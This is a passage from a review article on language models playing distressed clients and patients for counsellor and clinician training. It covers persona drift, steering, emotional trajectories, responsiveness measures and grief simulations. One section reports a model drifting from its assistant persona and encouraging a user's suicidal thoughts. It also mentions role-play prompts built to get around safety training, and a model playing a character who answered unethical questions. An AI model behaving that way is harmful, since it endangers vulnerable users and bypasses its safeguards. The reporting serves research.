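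One experiment tested whether steering affected how often the model predicted that a user would give up on an unhelpful assistant. The researchers showed it 735 real conversations of eight exchanges and asked after each exchange whether the user would leave. The model predicted that the user would leave in 48 per cent of conversations without steering and in 67 per cent at the highest steering strength, $\alpha = 0.3$.

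Steering did not improve the timing of departures. The model named the right exchange in 4.4 per cent of conversations both without steering and at the highest strength. At the highest strength, it put about 15 per cent of departures at the very first exchange, which is no more useful to a trainee than a client who never leaves. Gemini 3 Flash, without steering, named the right exchange in 10.7 per cent of conversations.

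Steering exaggerated other behaviour too. The researchers had the model play a struggling mathematics student and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages showing | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| Mistakes | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Clarification questions | 37% | 75% | 73% |

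Misunderstandings became more realistic, but doubt and mistakes became much too common. When the model also had a profile of an individual student, strong steering tended to hide that student's particular habits. This is a serious drawback for simulated clients, because steering can make Dennis more like a typical chatbot user when he needs to be more like himself.

Jeong and colleagues also tracked activation along the user direction through 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The simulated user wrote new lines, while the assistant's replies came from the original conversation. Activation fell over the turns, whether the prompt contained only the user's goal or a full profile. Demographic details raised the average activation, but it then fell more steeply.

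In the model's activations, this looks like a return to the assistant persona. It's only indirect evidence about behaviour, because activation correlated weakly with whether the simulated student interacted like the real one (0.20), though more strongly with writing style (0.52).

### Distress can pull a model either way

The Assistant Axis seems at first to contradict all this. Lu and colleagues had their three models chat as ordinary assistants for up to 15 turns about coding, writing, philosophy or the user's emotional problems. The models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing, but drifted away from it with emotionally troubled users, sometimes with dangerous results. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

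A model acting as an assistant to a distressed person becomes less like an assistant over the conversation, while a model playing the distressed person becomes more like one. This is partly because they start in different places. The ordinary assistant starts near the assistant end of the axis, so it has little room to move except away from it. A simulated client starts elsewhere, so if the role weakens, the model can go back to behaving like an assistant.

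The user's messages are the other part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. The model moved away from the assistant persona when users made emotional disclosures or asked it to write in a particular voice. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept it in that persona.

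They also saw a character weaken while Qwen was playing it. They told Qwen to act as a dealer in inside information, which put it far from the assistant's end. Questions about the dealer's background moved it further away, but questions about how to research investments moved it back. After enough of the investment questions, Qwen refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs, although it had been answering unethical questions without hesitation.

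An assistant helping a simulated client reads one disclosure of pain after another, while the model playing the client reads calm, constructive questions, some of which resemble an assistant's usual tasks. The model has to draw on Dennis's life to answer when the counsellor asks what the house sounds like at four in the morning. But if she asks for three things he could do this week, an assistant would naturally reply with a tidy list.

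This explanation fits the results on both sides, but no experiment has confirmed it by tracking both speakers in one counselling conversation. Lu and colleagues used models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) to play the troubled users, but they measured only the model playing the assistant.

Keeping an assistant stable may also conflict with simulating a client. Lu and colleagues prevented drift by keeping activations from falling below a set point on the Assistant Axis. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on role-play prompts designed to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The same limit could hold a simulated client close to the assistant, which designers of difficult clients want to avoid.

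### Length or the other speaker

The best evidence that dialogue length itself weakens personas comes from the scripted dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The user never praised, encouraged or otherwise reacted to the character, so the two speakers couldn't reinforce each other's drift. Personas still weakened, even in interviews about the character's own life. But the model's replies stayed in the dialogue history, so early slips could have served as examples for later replies.

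The same study shows that length isn't enough to predict how much a character will fade. Interviews and practical requests had different effects, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. Similarly, in the work of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, simulated students' ADHD traits faded in free conversation but hardly at all under fixed questions. With a neutral interviewer, the simulated women with eating disorders even became slightly more ill.

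Pressure on a simulated patient to improve may weaken the persona much faster than gradual fading does. The simulated depressed patients in PSI-Bench, who talked to an encouraging AI therapist, began to move beyond their problems at about the third turn. The profile had little time to lose its influence by then, so a tendency to cooperate is a more likely reason, whether or not the therapist encourages it. Gradual fading could still weaken the persona further later in the session.

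None of these studies compares a neutral listener with one who presses for improvement while keeping the client and the dialogue length the same. The method of cutting dialogues at several points could be adapted for this comparison. A researcher would write two sets of counsellor's messages to Dennis, one neutral and one encouraging, stop the conversations after 5, 20 and 60 turns, and end each with the same question about Maureen. Differences in the answers between stopping points would show the effect of a longer history, and differences between the two sets would show the effect of the counsellor's approach.

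### Beyond fifty turns

Few studies have tested distressed characters over long dialogues. Abdulhai and colleagues ran dialogues of up to 60 turns, but they used small models and a therapist who pushed the patient to open up. The patients in Steenstra and colleagues' red-teaming study sometimes spoke 48 times in a session, but raters scored each transcript as a whole, so the scores can't show whether the patient changed between the beginning and the end.

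No study described here has tested whether a 2026 model can keep up a distressed persona for more than 50 turns. The 28-turn study by Leins and colleagues is closest in method, but their students weren't in distress. Much longer tests exist for coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined the assistant's own persona in 23 leading models, including one session of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Compaction, which replaces the old history with something shorter, did not reliably undo the drift.

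That last result matters for clients who return week after week, because designers often condense earlier sessions to fit them into the prompt. If a summary keeps Dennis's drifted manner along with the facts, he could begin his third session already sounding like an assistant. In *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays a student who brings a new event to counselling each week, in sessions of up to 24 turns. The study scores how well the AI counsellor follows the student's changing life, but not whether the student remains the same person from week to week.

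## Whether simulated distress changes as human distress does

A simulated client can stay in character for a whole session and still appear less distressed only because the conversation is nearly over and the model writes a hopeful ending. A trainee cannot learn what helps clients by practising on simulations that recover this way.

In November 2026, Gong and colleagues published the most detailed study of this problem. They tracked clients' emotions message by message in ten sets of counselling dialogues, and compared how the conversations developed and how they ended.

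### Ten sets of dialogues and a model to label them

The main human dataset for comparison is ESConv, which contains 1,300 typed conversations in which people discuss a personal problem with a peer supporter. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that the supporters were crowdworkers who had passed a test after a tutorial on emotional support.

Two more sets are partly human. AnnoMI contains 133 staged demonstrations of motivational interviewing. PsyDial keeps the messages of real Chinese counsellors, lightly edited, but GPT-4o rewrote everything their clients said. Models wrote the other seven sets entirely. CACTUS, PsychEval, SimPsyDial and PsyChain already existed. Gong and colleagues generated the remaining three, which contain 2,050 crisis-line conversations in total, with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model wrote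 some of these conversations in a single pass, while in others one model played the client and another the counsellor.

GPT-5.6 Luna gave each message one of 38 emotion labels. The researchers converted these into a sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and a distress score from 0 to 1. They checked the labels only against other models' labels. On 705 client messages from ESConv, Luna agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 (kappa 0.68) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (kappa 0.64), but models can make the same mistakes.

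*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, gives a rough idea of how such labels compare with human ones. It tested the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B on 493 messages from a crisis line. The model's labels matched those of the human annotators 37 per cent of the time for emotion and 84 per cent for sentiment, compared with 58 per cent for random guessing. Luna is a stronger model and probably does better, but its broad sentiment labels still seem more reliable than its choice between, say, "hopeless" and "worthless".

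### Endings that are too happy and endings that are too bleak

Nearly all the ESConv conversations began with negative feeling, and about two thirds ended with positive feeling. Some of the generated sets had a larger share of positive endings, and others had a smaller share.

| Dialogues | Who wrote them | End positive | Sentiment changes from one client message to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 67% | 39% |
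| PsyChain | Several models working together | 88% | 22% |
| SimPsyDial | Two copies of GPT-4 | 84% | 33% |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, both speakers | 78% | 21% |
| New, single writer, fuller instructions | One model, both speakers | 61% | 24% |
| New, single writer, first version | One model, both speakers | 48% | 14% |
| PsychEval | GPT-5, both speakers | 48% | 51% |
| New, two models, fuller instructions | One model per speaker | 20% | 12% |
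| New, two models, first version | One model per speaker | 7% | 6% |

The clients in PsyChain and SimPsyDial fit the description of the over-compliant client, as do the simulated depressed patients in PSI-Bench, who began to recover at about the third turn. In the new two-model dialogues, however, the client's sentiment often never changed: it stayed the same from beginning to end in 57 per cent of dialogues in the first version and 44 per cent in the later one. Models can evidently produce clients who don't improve, so over-compliance isn't universal.

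Part of the difference comes from the instructions. Gong and colleagues told their simulated clients to be reluctant, to doubt any suggestion, and to stay with a painful feeling instead of moving to solutions. SimPsyDial also used a separate model for each speaker, but its clients were not told to resist, and its counsellor asked them near the end to summarise their improvement.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the new single-writer dialogues had much the same instructions for the client and ended positively far more often. A single writer can prepare for the ending. The pairs of models often continued past a natural stopping point until the software cut them off, and sometimes the client began to talk like the counsellor.

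The human figure of 67 per cent is not a target for every simulation either. Crowdworkers offering peer support aren't therapists, and ESConv leaves out conversations judged low-quality, which may have included many where the support failed. In *EMPATH*, a similar 71 per cent of 2,478 crisis-line conversations about grief ended positive, but the set includes only people who answered an optional survey afterwards, and those who left angry may not have bothered. Only 28 per cent of the staged AnnoMI sessions ended positive, though many of those clients came about a habit such as drinking and weren't especially upset to begin with. A client in real therapy might also leave an early session feeling worse after talking about something painful for the first time.

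### How clients get from distress to relief

A simulated client can end a conversation in a plausible emotional state without having reached it in a plausible way. Gong and colleagues counted a client as recovered in any message with a distress score of 0.33 or less, which in practice meant feelings such as hope or gratitude. In ESConv, the first such message came a little over halfway through the conversation on average. Only about half of the client's messages after that still counted as recovered, so people who had begun to feel better often slipped back, at least for a message or two.

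Generated clients tend to follow the course their designers planned. The plan for each CACTUS dialogue stated which healthier thought the client should reach, and a direct jump from self-doubt to hope was among the most common changes of emotion. In ESConv, whose conversations are between people, the five most common pairs of consecutive emotions were all repetitions, such as stress followed by stress. PsychEval's designers asked for ups and downs, some resistance and a change of subject or two, and the sentiment of the resulting clients changed in half of all steps, more often than in any human set.

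In the later single-writer dialogues, clients who moved directly from negative to positive feeling typically first did so at their 16th message, compared with the 6th in ESConv. Those dialogues were about three times as long as ESConv's, so the later shift doesn't mean that the clients recovered more slowly.

Real people's distress also changes in more varied ways than simulated distress does. To compare these patterns, the researchers stretched or compressed each client's distress trajectory to the same length and sorted the trajectories into five shapes.

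| Dialogues | Early relief | Late relief | Moderate distress throughout | Steady fall from high distress | High distress, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 30% | 27% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| CACTUS | 25% | 34% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| SimPsyDial | 24% | 29% | 14% | 26% | 7% |
| PsychEval | 8% | 10% | 56% | 14% | 12% |
| PsyChain | 2% | 17% | 1% | 57% | 22% |
| New, two models, first version | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 93% |

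SimPsyDial came closest to the human mix of trajectories, probably in part because each of its clients was based on a different real help-seeking post. But in every generated set, two clients picked at random had more similar trajectories than two people in ESConv. The fifty widowers showed the same lack of variety in what they said. Generating fifty more from the same prompt would add new details, such as different boilers and television programmes, but few new ways for distress to change during a session.

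Staged sessions between people were also less varied than ESConv, and 64 per cent of the AnnoMI clients stayed moderately distressed throughout. Some of the sameness may therefore come from acting out a prepared case, whether the performer is a person or a model.

### Real therapy videos against generated sessions

Peer support only loosely resembles therapy, so a comparison with therapy itself is useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, collected 76 videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from sites such as YouTube. They compared the 58 videos about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships with ten samples of CACTUS dialogues about the same problems.

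The researchers measured emotion with a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). They averaged the ratings over a sliding ten-word window of each speaker's words to track how that speaker's emotion changed.

| Client's words | Therapy videos | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Average valence, from −1 to 1 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Variability of valence | 0.131 | 0.152 |
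| Average arousal, from −1 to 1 | −0.101 | −0.026 |
| Variability of arousal | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Speed of return to usual valence | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of valence between two clients in the same set | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Average valence was identical, so comparing only overall tone would not have revealed a problem. But the generated clients used more intense language, and they returned to their usual level faster after a swing in valence. The difference in return speed was significant in all ten samples.

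Wang and colleagues conclude that emotions vary more in real counselling sessions than in generated ones. This holds for the counsellors, but for clients it depends on the measure. The generated clients varied slightly more in valence, though the difference was significant in only one of ten samples. The real clients varied more in arousal, and that difference was significant in six of the ten.

The correlations between clients' emotional courses are more informative. Pairs of real clients showed almost no correlation, while pairs of generated clients showed a slight one, which suggests that CACTUS clients tend to follow a shared path. The researchers emphasize that the correlation between real and generated clients was also near zero. A perfect simulation would get the same result, because real clients resembled one another no more closely, so this finding doesn't support the researchers'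 conclusion that the generated clients fail to emulate real emotional courses.

Some of the "real" clients were probably acting. The researchers' search terms included "CBT role play", and they judged the videos' credibility partly from the channel owners and the numbers of views and likes. A dictionary also misses much of what people mean. If Dennis said sarcastically, "Lovely, another evening with the weatherman," it would count "lovely" as pleasant, and it would find hardly any emotion in "Maureen's coat's still on the hook."

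### Measuring whether the client responds

Gong and colleagues also measured whether the client was reacting to the counsellor, which can't be judged from how the client's distress ended or the shape of its path. They took every run of three messages (one from the client, the counsellor's reply, and the client's next message) and measured how much the counsellor's reply helps to predict the client's next level of distress, once the current level is known.

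Let $X$ be the client's current distress (low, medium or high), $Y$ the distress in the next message, and $Z$ what the counsellor did in between. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(Z;Y \mid X)=\sum_{x,z,y} p(x,z,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares two predictions of the client's next state, one made with knowledge of the counsellor's reply and one without. If the reply makes no difference, the two predictions are equal, so the logarithm and the total are both zero. The researchers calculated the total once with $Z$ as the counsellor's strategy (one of eight kinds, such as a question, a suggestion or reassurance) and once with $Z$ as the emotion the counsellor expressed.

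Imagine 100 moments at which Dennis is highly distressed. In 50 of them the counsellor reflects his feelings back to him, and his distress has eased by his next message 30 times. In the other 50 she gives advice, and it eases 20 times. Overall, it eases in half of the cases. The measure is then

$$2\times\left(0.30\,\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.20\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)\approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

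If his distress eased 25 times after each kind of reply, the result would be zero. So a result of a few hundredths of a bit can reflect a difference a counsellor would care about.

A client can look responsive when he isn't, either because a limited number of messages will always contain some accidental patterns or because both speakers' behaviour changes as the conversation progresses. If the counsellor always asks questions early and gives advice late, and Dennis always cheers up late, then advice will seem to cheer him up even if he ignores it. To correct for both problems, the researchers shuffled the counsellors' replies among moments when clients were equally distressed and the conversation was in the same fifth of its length. They then subtracted the average score of the shuffled versions from the original score.

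| Dialogues | Responsiveness to strategy, thousandths of a bit | Responsiveness to emotion, thousandths of a bit |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv (people) | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| PsyDial (real counsellors, rewritten clients) | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| AnnoMI (people, staged) | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| CACTUS | 39.9 | 9.4 |
| PsychEval | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| SimPsyDial | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| PsyChain | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| New, single writer, fuller instructions | 14.3 | 7.3 |
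| New, single writer, first version | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| New, two models, fuller instructions | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| New, two models, first version | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The human score for strategy corresponds to Dennis's distress easing after about 62 per cent of replies of one kind and 38 per cent of the other. The score for the new two-model dialogues corresponds to about 53 and 47 per cent.

All the wholly generated sets scored well below ESConv on emotion. CACTUS and PsychEval matched it on strategy, but one model wrote both speakers in those sets. A model that generates both sides can place a suitable counsellor message just before a planned improvement in the client, so the two messages fit together without the client having reacted to anything.

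The staged AnnoMI sessions are the strongest evidence against treating a low score as a sign that a machine wrote the dialogue. Two people produced each session, yet the sessions scored lower for strategy than SimPsyDial. A demonstration for a training video also follows a plan, and the client may be meant to agree in the end whatever the counsellor says.

The score also depends on both speakers. In the later two-model dialogues, reassurance and suggestions made up 86 per cent of the counsellor's messages, whereas no strategy exceeded 24 per cent in ESConv. A client can hardly show a different reaction to questions if the counsellor rarely asks any. PsyDial, which used real counsellors' messages and clients written by GPT-4o, scored much higher than the two-model sets. However, GPT-4o could see the counsellors' later messages when writing the clients' replies, so the comparison doesn't establish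 how much the counsellors contributed to the higher score. The low scores show that the exchange lacks responsiveness, but a better counsellor might have drawn more responsive behaviour from the same simulated client.

The categories are also coarse. "What was she like?" and "Have you considered that it's been five weeks?" both count as questions, so if Dennis warms to one and bristles at the other, the measure may average the two reactions and hide the difference. Gong and colleagues also point out that the measure captures how well one message predicts the next, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

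### What more explicit instructions repaired

The researchers tried to correct each fault by adding instructions to the prompt. In one addition, they told the model that the client shouldn't recover just because the conversation was nearing its end, and that real relief should build up over several turns. In another, they told it to make the client's feelings depend on whether the counsellor's last message was warm and well judged or detached and formulaic. For each measure, they generated 100 dialogues with the original prompt and 100 with the relevant addition. They first tested GPT-4o, then repeated the tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

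| Measure (original prompt → with addition) | ESConv | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End positive | 67% | 53 → 58% | 70 → 71% | 64 → 71% | 44 → 51% |
| Share of relief that comes in the last fifth | 50% | 38 → 46% | 81 → 63% | 64 → 51% | 62 → 52% |
| Messages still recovered after the first | 53% | 41 → 46% | 17 → 20% | 20 → 28% | 24 → 27% |
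| Clients with the most common path | 30% | 42 → 36% | 72 → 60% | 56 → 51% | 51 → 50% |
| Responsiveness to strategy, thousandths of a bit | 39 | 7 → 13 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 12 | 11 → 8 |
| Responsiveness to emotion, thousandths of a bit | 19 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 9 → 8 |

Instructions about how the client's distress should change over the conversation often worked. The three newer models had placed most of the client's relief in the final fifth of the conversation, and all three spread it out more when told to. Telling the models to react to the counsellor hardly worked. GPT-4o's responsiveness to the counsellor's strategy nearly doubled, but only to a third of the human level, and the newer models' responsiveness barely changed or fell.

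The newer models weren't generally closer to people, either. With the original prompt, relief was much less lasting in their clients than in GPT-4o's, and more of their clients followed the same path as one another, including nearly three quarters of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Perhaps the newer models stick more closely to the instruction to be sceptical, so that every client is sceptical in the same way. With only 100 dialogues per condition, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

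These tests may also understate what instructions can do. The added instructions left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including a timetable that reserved messages 7 to 60 for exploration and 61 to 76 for winding up. Telling the model "don't recover because the end is near" conflicted with that timetable.

The more important limitation is that one model wrote each of these dialogues from beginning to end, whereas a simulated client in a training course answers a person who hasn't yet written the next message. Nobody has tested whether the same instructions would make that client more responsive. Gong and colleagues also didn't test systems such as PatientAct, in which software withholds a memory until the counsellor has earned enough trust. Such systems may do better on this measure than any wording of the prompt, because they don't leave the client's reaction to what the model has learned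 about how a session should go.

### Feelings that arrive before their cause

There are fewer measurements of live role-play, but they also show a difference in pacing. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* found that simulated clients set out their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players did. The counsellors adapted by spending more of their time reflecting facts back and less steering the conversation.

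Here too, the totals can match while the details differ. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes 240 conversations in which one model played a person seeking support and GPT-5.4 played a chatbot. The simulated people revealed an average of 9.0 out of 21 kinds of personal information, compared with 9.1 for clients in real counselling transcripts. But they revealed how depressed they were in 86 per cent of conversations, compared with 27 per cent for real clients. They revealed their sex in only 25 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for real clients, who often mention it in passing. The simulated people led with their symptoms even though they had been told to treat personal details as private.

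In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) studied the timing of emotion outside counselling, using chats in which people at American colleges and other organisations reported thefts, noise and suspicious behaviour to a safety dispatcher. Their model, also called VicSim, was a version of Llama 2 7B trained on these chats. A second model classified messages as real or generated, and VicSim was trained to write messages that the second model would classify as real. VicSim and GPT-4 then wrote the reporting person's messages from a summary of the incident and the earlier part of the real chat.

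Real people expressed most of their negative feeling in about the first 40 per cent of the conversation. VicSim followed a similar course, but GPT-4 did not. Training a small model on real conversations thus helped it match this timing better than a much larger assistant did. Both models had the real person's earlier messages to set the tone, which made the task easier than keeping up a whole conversation.

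VicSim expressed emotion at roughly the same points as people did, but not in the same amounts. Its messages averaged 15 to 17 words, depending on the version, compared with about 10 for people. When it described a situation over several messages in a row, it used about twice as many positive words as people did and about 50 per cent more negative words. Its messages were most emotional when they contained invented details. Among messages whose details mostly didn't match the incident, 68 per cent of VicSim's expressed negative feeling, compared with 22 per cent of people's. Li and colleagues suggest that the model resorts to emotional language when the summary contains too few facts.

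A summary can also make VicSim express a feeling too early. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains about a neighbour's singing, and the dispatcher promises to let the officers know. The real person replied, "Excellent, thank you." VicSim replied that 20 minutes had gone by, that nobody had come, and that it was getting frustrated. The summary it was given in advance covered the whole incident, including a 20-minute wait and the caller's frustration, but both came later in the real chat.

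A client profile can cause the same mistake. If the profile describes Dennis as breaking down when he talks about the car park, the model may write him as crying before the counsellor has asked where he was that day.

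## Whether models can portray grief and shock

Language models have many examples of grief to learn from in novels, memoirs and online forums. However, people in mourning often don't behave as others expect, so a model that has learned the expected behavior could portray grief convincingly but inaccurately.

### How grief varies

People usually expect grief to follow five stages: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* recounts that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described them in 1969 after interviewing dying patients, and extended them to the patients' families. Grief researchers have mostly dropped the idea. *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers* lists their objections, including the lack of evidence and the pressure on mourners to follow a set course. *Grief and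 grief support needs in Canada* calls stage models "thoroughly debunked".

The public still believes that grief comes in stages. In *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs*, 94.8 per cent of an Italian sample, which included health and social care professionals, agreed that grief begins with denial and ends with acceptance. A model trained on public writing has presumably learned the stages too, and a rater who believes in them may find a simulated client especially realistic if it goes through them in order.

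*Application of the dual process model in end-of-life and bereavement interventions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a different account, the dual process model, in which mourners move back and forth between the loss itself and rebuilding daily life. When Dennis, the invented widower, turns from Maureen to the boiler, he may be avoiding his feelings, or he may just need the boiler to work. Researchers still know little about how mourners move between the two.

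Diary studies show some of the variation in grief. *Daily life after the death of a loved one* (Ergun, Topal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies in which bereaved people reported on their lives at least once a day for a week or more. In one, 38 people answered questions five times a day for two weeks. Their sadness about the death fluctuated most, followed by intrusive thoughts and yearning. They most often gave the lowest possible answer to questions about numbness, avoiding reminders and feeling that part of oneself had died. They had lost someone six years earlier on average, so numbness may be more common in the first weeks. In another study, the self-reported well-being of 19 recently widowed women improved over 12 weeks and fluctuated less.

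Grief also includes pleasant feelings. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* describes yearning as often "bittersweet", because it combines pain with good memories.

People's first reactions to a death differ even more. *The Effect of Life Stages on the Experience* reports how people remembered being told of an unexpected, violent death. Many described confusion, detachment or apathy. One said she would have attacked the doctor if her husband hadn't stepped in, while another said, "I shook his hand and thanked him."

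A faithful simulation would therefore let sadness come and go, mix ordinary talk with expressions of pain, and have different people react differently to the same news. The right pace for these changes within a conversation is less clear, because the diary studies measured them over hours and days. They don't show how often Dennis should return to the subject of Maureen in a 50-minute session.

Models might exaggerate grief because much writing about it is done from memory. In a study that Ergun and colleagues reviewed, people remembered their yearning, disbelief and loneliness as stronger than they had reported at the time. A model that learned from such writing may portray an ordinary day of grief as worse than it would have been.

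Playing a grieving person is a different task from imitating someone who has died, as "griefbots" do for the bereaved. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) compares such an avatar to an improvising actor who has studied a sketch of the dead person. If a model played Maureen, Dennis could judge the likeness from memory. If he cried, that would show that the avatar had affected him, but not that a model could play a man in his position.

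### Directing a patient's emotions

The most detailed attempt to simulate shock is a system for practising conversations about terminal illness. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its 20 simulated patients on the hospital records of people with advanced cancer. A separate component, the Emotion Director, sets the emotion that the model playing the patient should express in its next reply.

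After each exchange, the Director rates the patient on two five-point scales. Intensity runs from almost flat to overwhelmed, and stability runs from fragmented speech to full composure. Because the scales are separate, a patient can be terrified and still speak in complete sentences. The Director then sets a target for each scale and adds a short note on the patient's attitude. For example, if a patient hears that the cancer has spread and says only "Okay, what happens next?", the Director might raise the intensity from 1 to 4, lower the stability from 5 to 2, and note that the news is sinking in. The software adds these instructions to the patient model's next prompt, but the model writes the reply.

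The researchers compared EmoPatient with two other simulated patients, one given only a profile and one also given a fixed description of how people react to such news. Each conversation lasted 15 turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the doctor. GPT-5-mini then scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 for shock, fear, breakdown (loss of emotional control) and mixed feelings. The table lists the scores for profile only, fixed description and EmoPatient, in that order.

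| Model playing the patient | Shock | Fear | Breakdown | Mixed feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.45, 3.03, 3.70 | 3.43, 3.92, 4.08 | 2.00, 2.72, 3.52 | 3.35, 3.40, 3.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60, 4.37, 4.22 | 3.65, 3.97, 4.10 | 2.68, 4.05, 4.71 | 2.80, 1.88, 2.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.38, 4.28, 4.27 | 3.95, 4.20, 4.37 | 2.44, 4.27, 4.61 | 3.80, 3.68, 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.92, 2.72, 4.65 | 3.32, 3.55, 3.82 | 1.05, 2.32, 3.55 | 1.35, 1.40, 1.65 |

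Models can evidently show strong distress when a designer asks for it. EmoPatient raised breakdown scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points over the profile alone. But for Claude and Gemini, the fixed description produced most of that gain and did at least as well as EmoPatient on shock. The Director made more difference to the two weaker models.

Claude barely improved at portraying mixed feelings, which matter a great deal in bereavement, and Gemini got worse. Claude's score rose by 0.07, while Gemini's fell by 0.27. It is apparently easier for a model to add fear to a reply than to express fear and hope together.

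The scoring guide covers only how strongly each emotion shows, although Wu and colleagues call the scores measures of emotional realism. A patient who calmly asks about treatment options gets the lowest score for shock, and so might the man who shook the doctor's hand. A patient who panicked in all 15 turns could get full marks for fear. Each dialogue received one score per emotion, so the scores can't show whether the patient's feelings rose and fell, which the Director is meant to control.

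The test also favours EmoPatient because the Director's intensity scale and the scoring guide use similar examples. One of the examples that define the scale begins "I'm really scared right now", and so does the guide's example of clearly expressed fear, so a simulated patient that imitates the scale's example will score well. No palliative care clinician rated the dialogues, and the researchers name such ratings as the next step.

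A simpler method is to write a rule for the character's emotions into the prompt. *A Large Language Model-Based Simulation Protocol Using ChatGPT* (Alefragkis, Aloizou and Chougia, 2026) describes a mother whose 22-year-old son entered intensive care four hours ago after a car crash. Visiting hours have ended and she refuses to leave. Her distress starts at 8 out of 10, falls by one or two points whenever the nurse responds with sympathy and respect, and rises by the same amount when the nurse is dismissive.

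By this rule, six good replies would bring her distress down to 2 or lower, even though her son is still in danger. A kind nurse might well get her to stop shouting in that time, but is unlikely to remove most of her fear. Separate scales for anger and fear would let her become quieter while she is still afraid.

### Practising bad news

Several research teams have tried simulated patients with doctors and medical students. The teams mostly asked whether users liked the practice and felt more confident, and paid less attention to whether the patients' emotions were realistic.

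In *Breaking bad news with reflective AI virtual experience (BRAVE)* (Karnieli-Miller and Elyoseph, 2026), 99 final-year medical students told a simulated patient that he had multiple sclerosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the patient, Oron, a 31-year-old triathlete, in a typed Hebrew conversation of up to 30 exchanges. Students' average confidence in breaking bad news rose from 6.95 to 7.62 out of 10, and they rated the conversation 4.27 out of 5.

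Only the students' comments address realism; neither figure measures it. Many called the patient, Oron, realistic, and one found it hard to believe he wasn't a real person, but the study gave them no actor or real patient to compare him with. The researchers acknowledge that Oron was pleasant and highly intelligent. That probably makes him easier for an assistant-trained model to play than someone bitter or inarticulate.

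Kishikawa, Morita and Kodera (2026), in *Large language model–based simulated patient training for heart failure palliative care communication*, had ten doctors in Japan talk to patients with advanced heart failure, played by GPT-4o-mini, for an average of 7.6 turns. The doctors rated the patients 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.5 for the authenticity of what they said. An eleventh session was stopped because the model began acting as the doctor, and the researchers left it out of their before-and-after comparison. The doctors' confidence in such conversations rose by 1.2 points out of 5, but their rating of how well they responded to patients' emotions rose by only 0.3, which could be due to chance.

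Two studies used a spoken phone call with Olivia, a 44-year-old woman who needs a biopsy after an abnormal mammogram. In *Development of a GPT-4–Powered Virtual Simulated Patient and Communication Training Platform*, Weisman, Sugarman and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that Olivia was anxious, would refuse a biopsy without a clear explanation and would get angry if the doctor lacked compassion. When testers ignored the recommended method for breaking bad news and showed no empathy, she became furious and hung up.

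But Olivia agreed to the biopsy more readily after a clear but unsympathetic explanation than after a clear and sympathetic one. The researchers couldn't get the model to give clarity and empathy equal weight, so a trainee could learn from her that sympathy gets in the way. She also sometimes gave answers as detailed and complete as an AI assistant's.

In *A Pilot Test of an AI Voice-Driven Simulation With Feedback*, Comulada, Ganz and colleagues (2025) then tried the call with ten medical students who had finished their first year. Nine strongly agreed that the training would increase their confidence, but only five strongly agreed that the call felt real.

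| Study | Evidence on realism | Evidence on users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EmoPatient | An LLM judge's scores for strength of emotion | None |
| BRAVE | Students' comments | 6.95 before, 7.62 after (out of 10) |
| Heart failure | 3.9 of 5 for realism, 3.5 for authenticity | 2.4 before, 3.6 after (out of 5) |
| Mammogram call | 5 of 10 strongly agreed it felt real | 9 of 10 strongly agreed it would help |

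Practice can raise a nervous student's confidence even when the patient isn't realistic, since just saying "multiple sclerosis" to someone for the first time may help. None of these studies had a control group that practised another way.

### Clients who have lost someone

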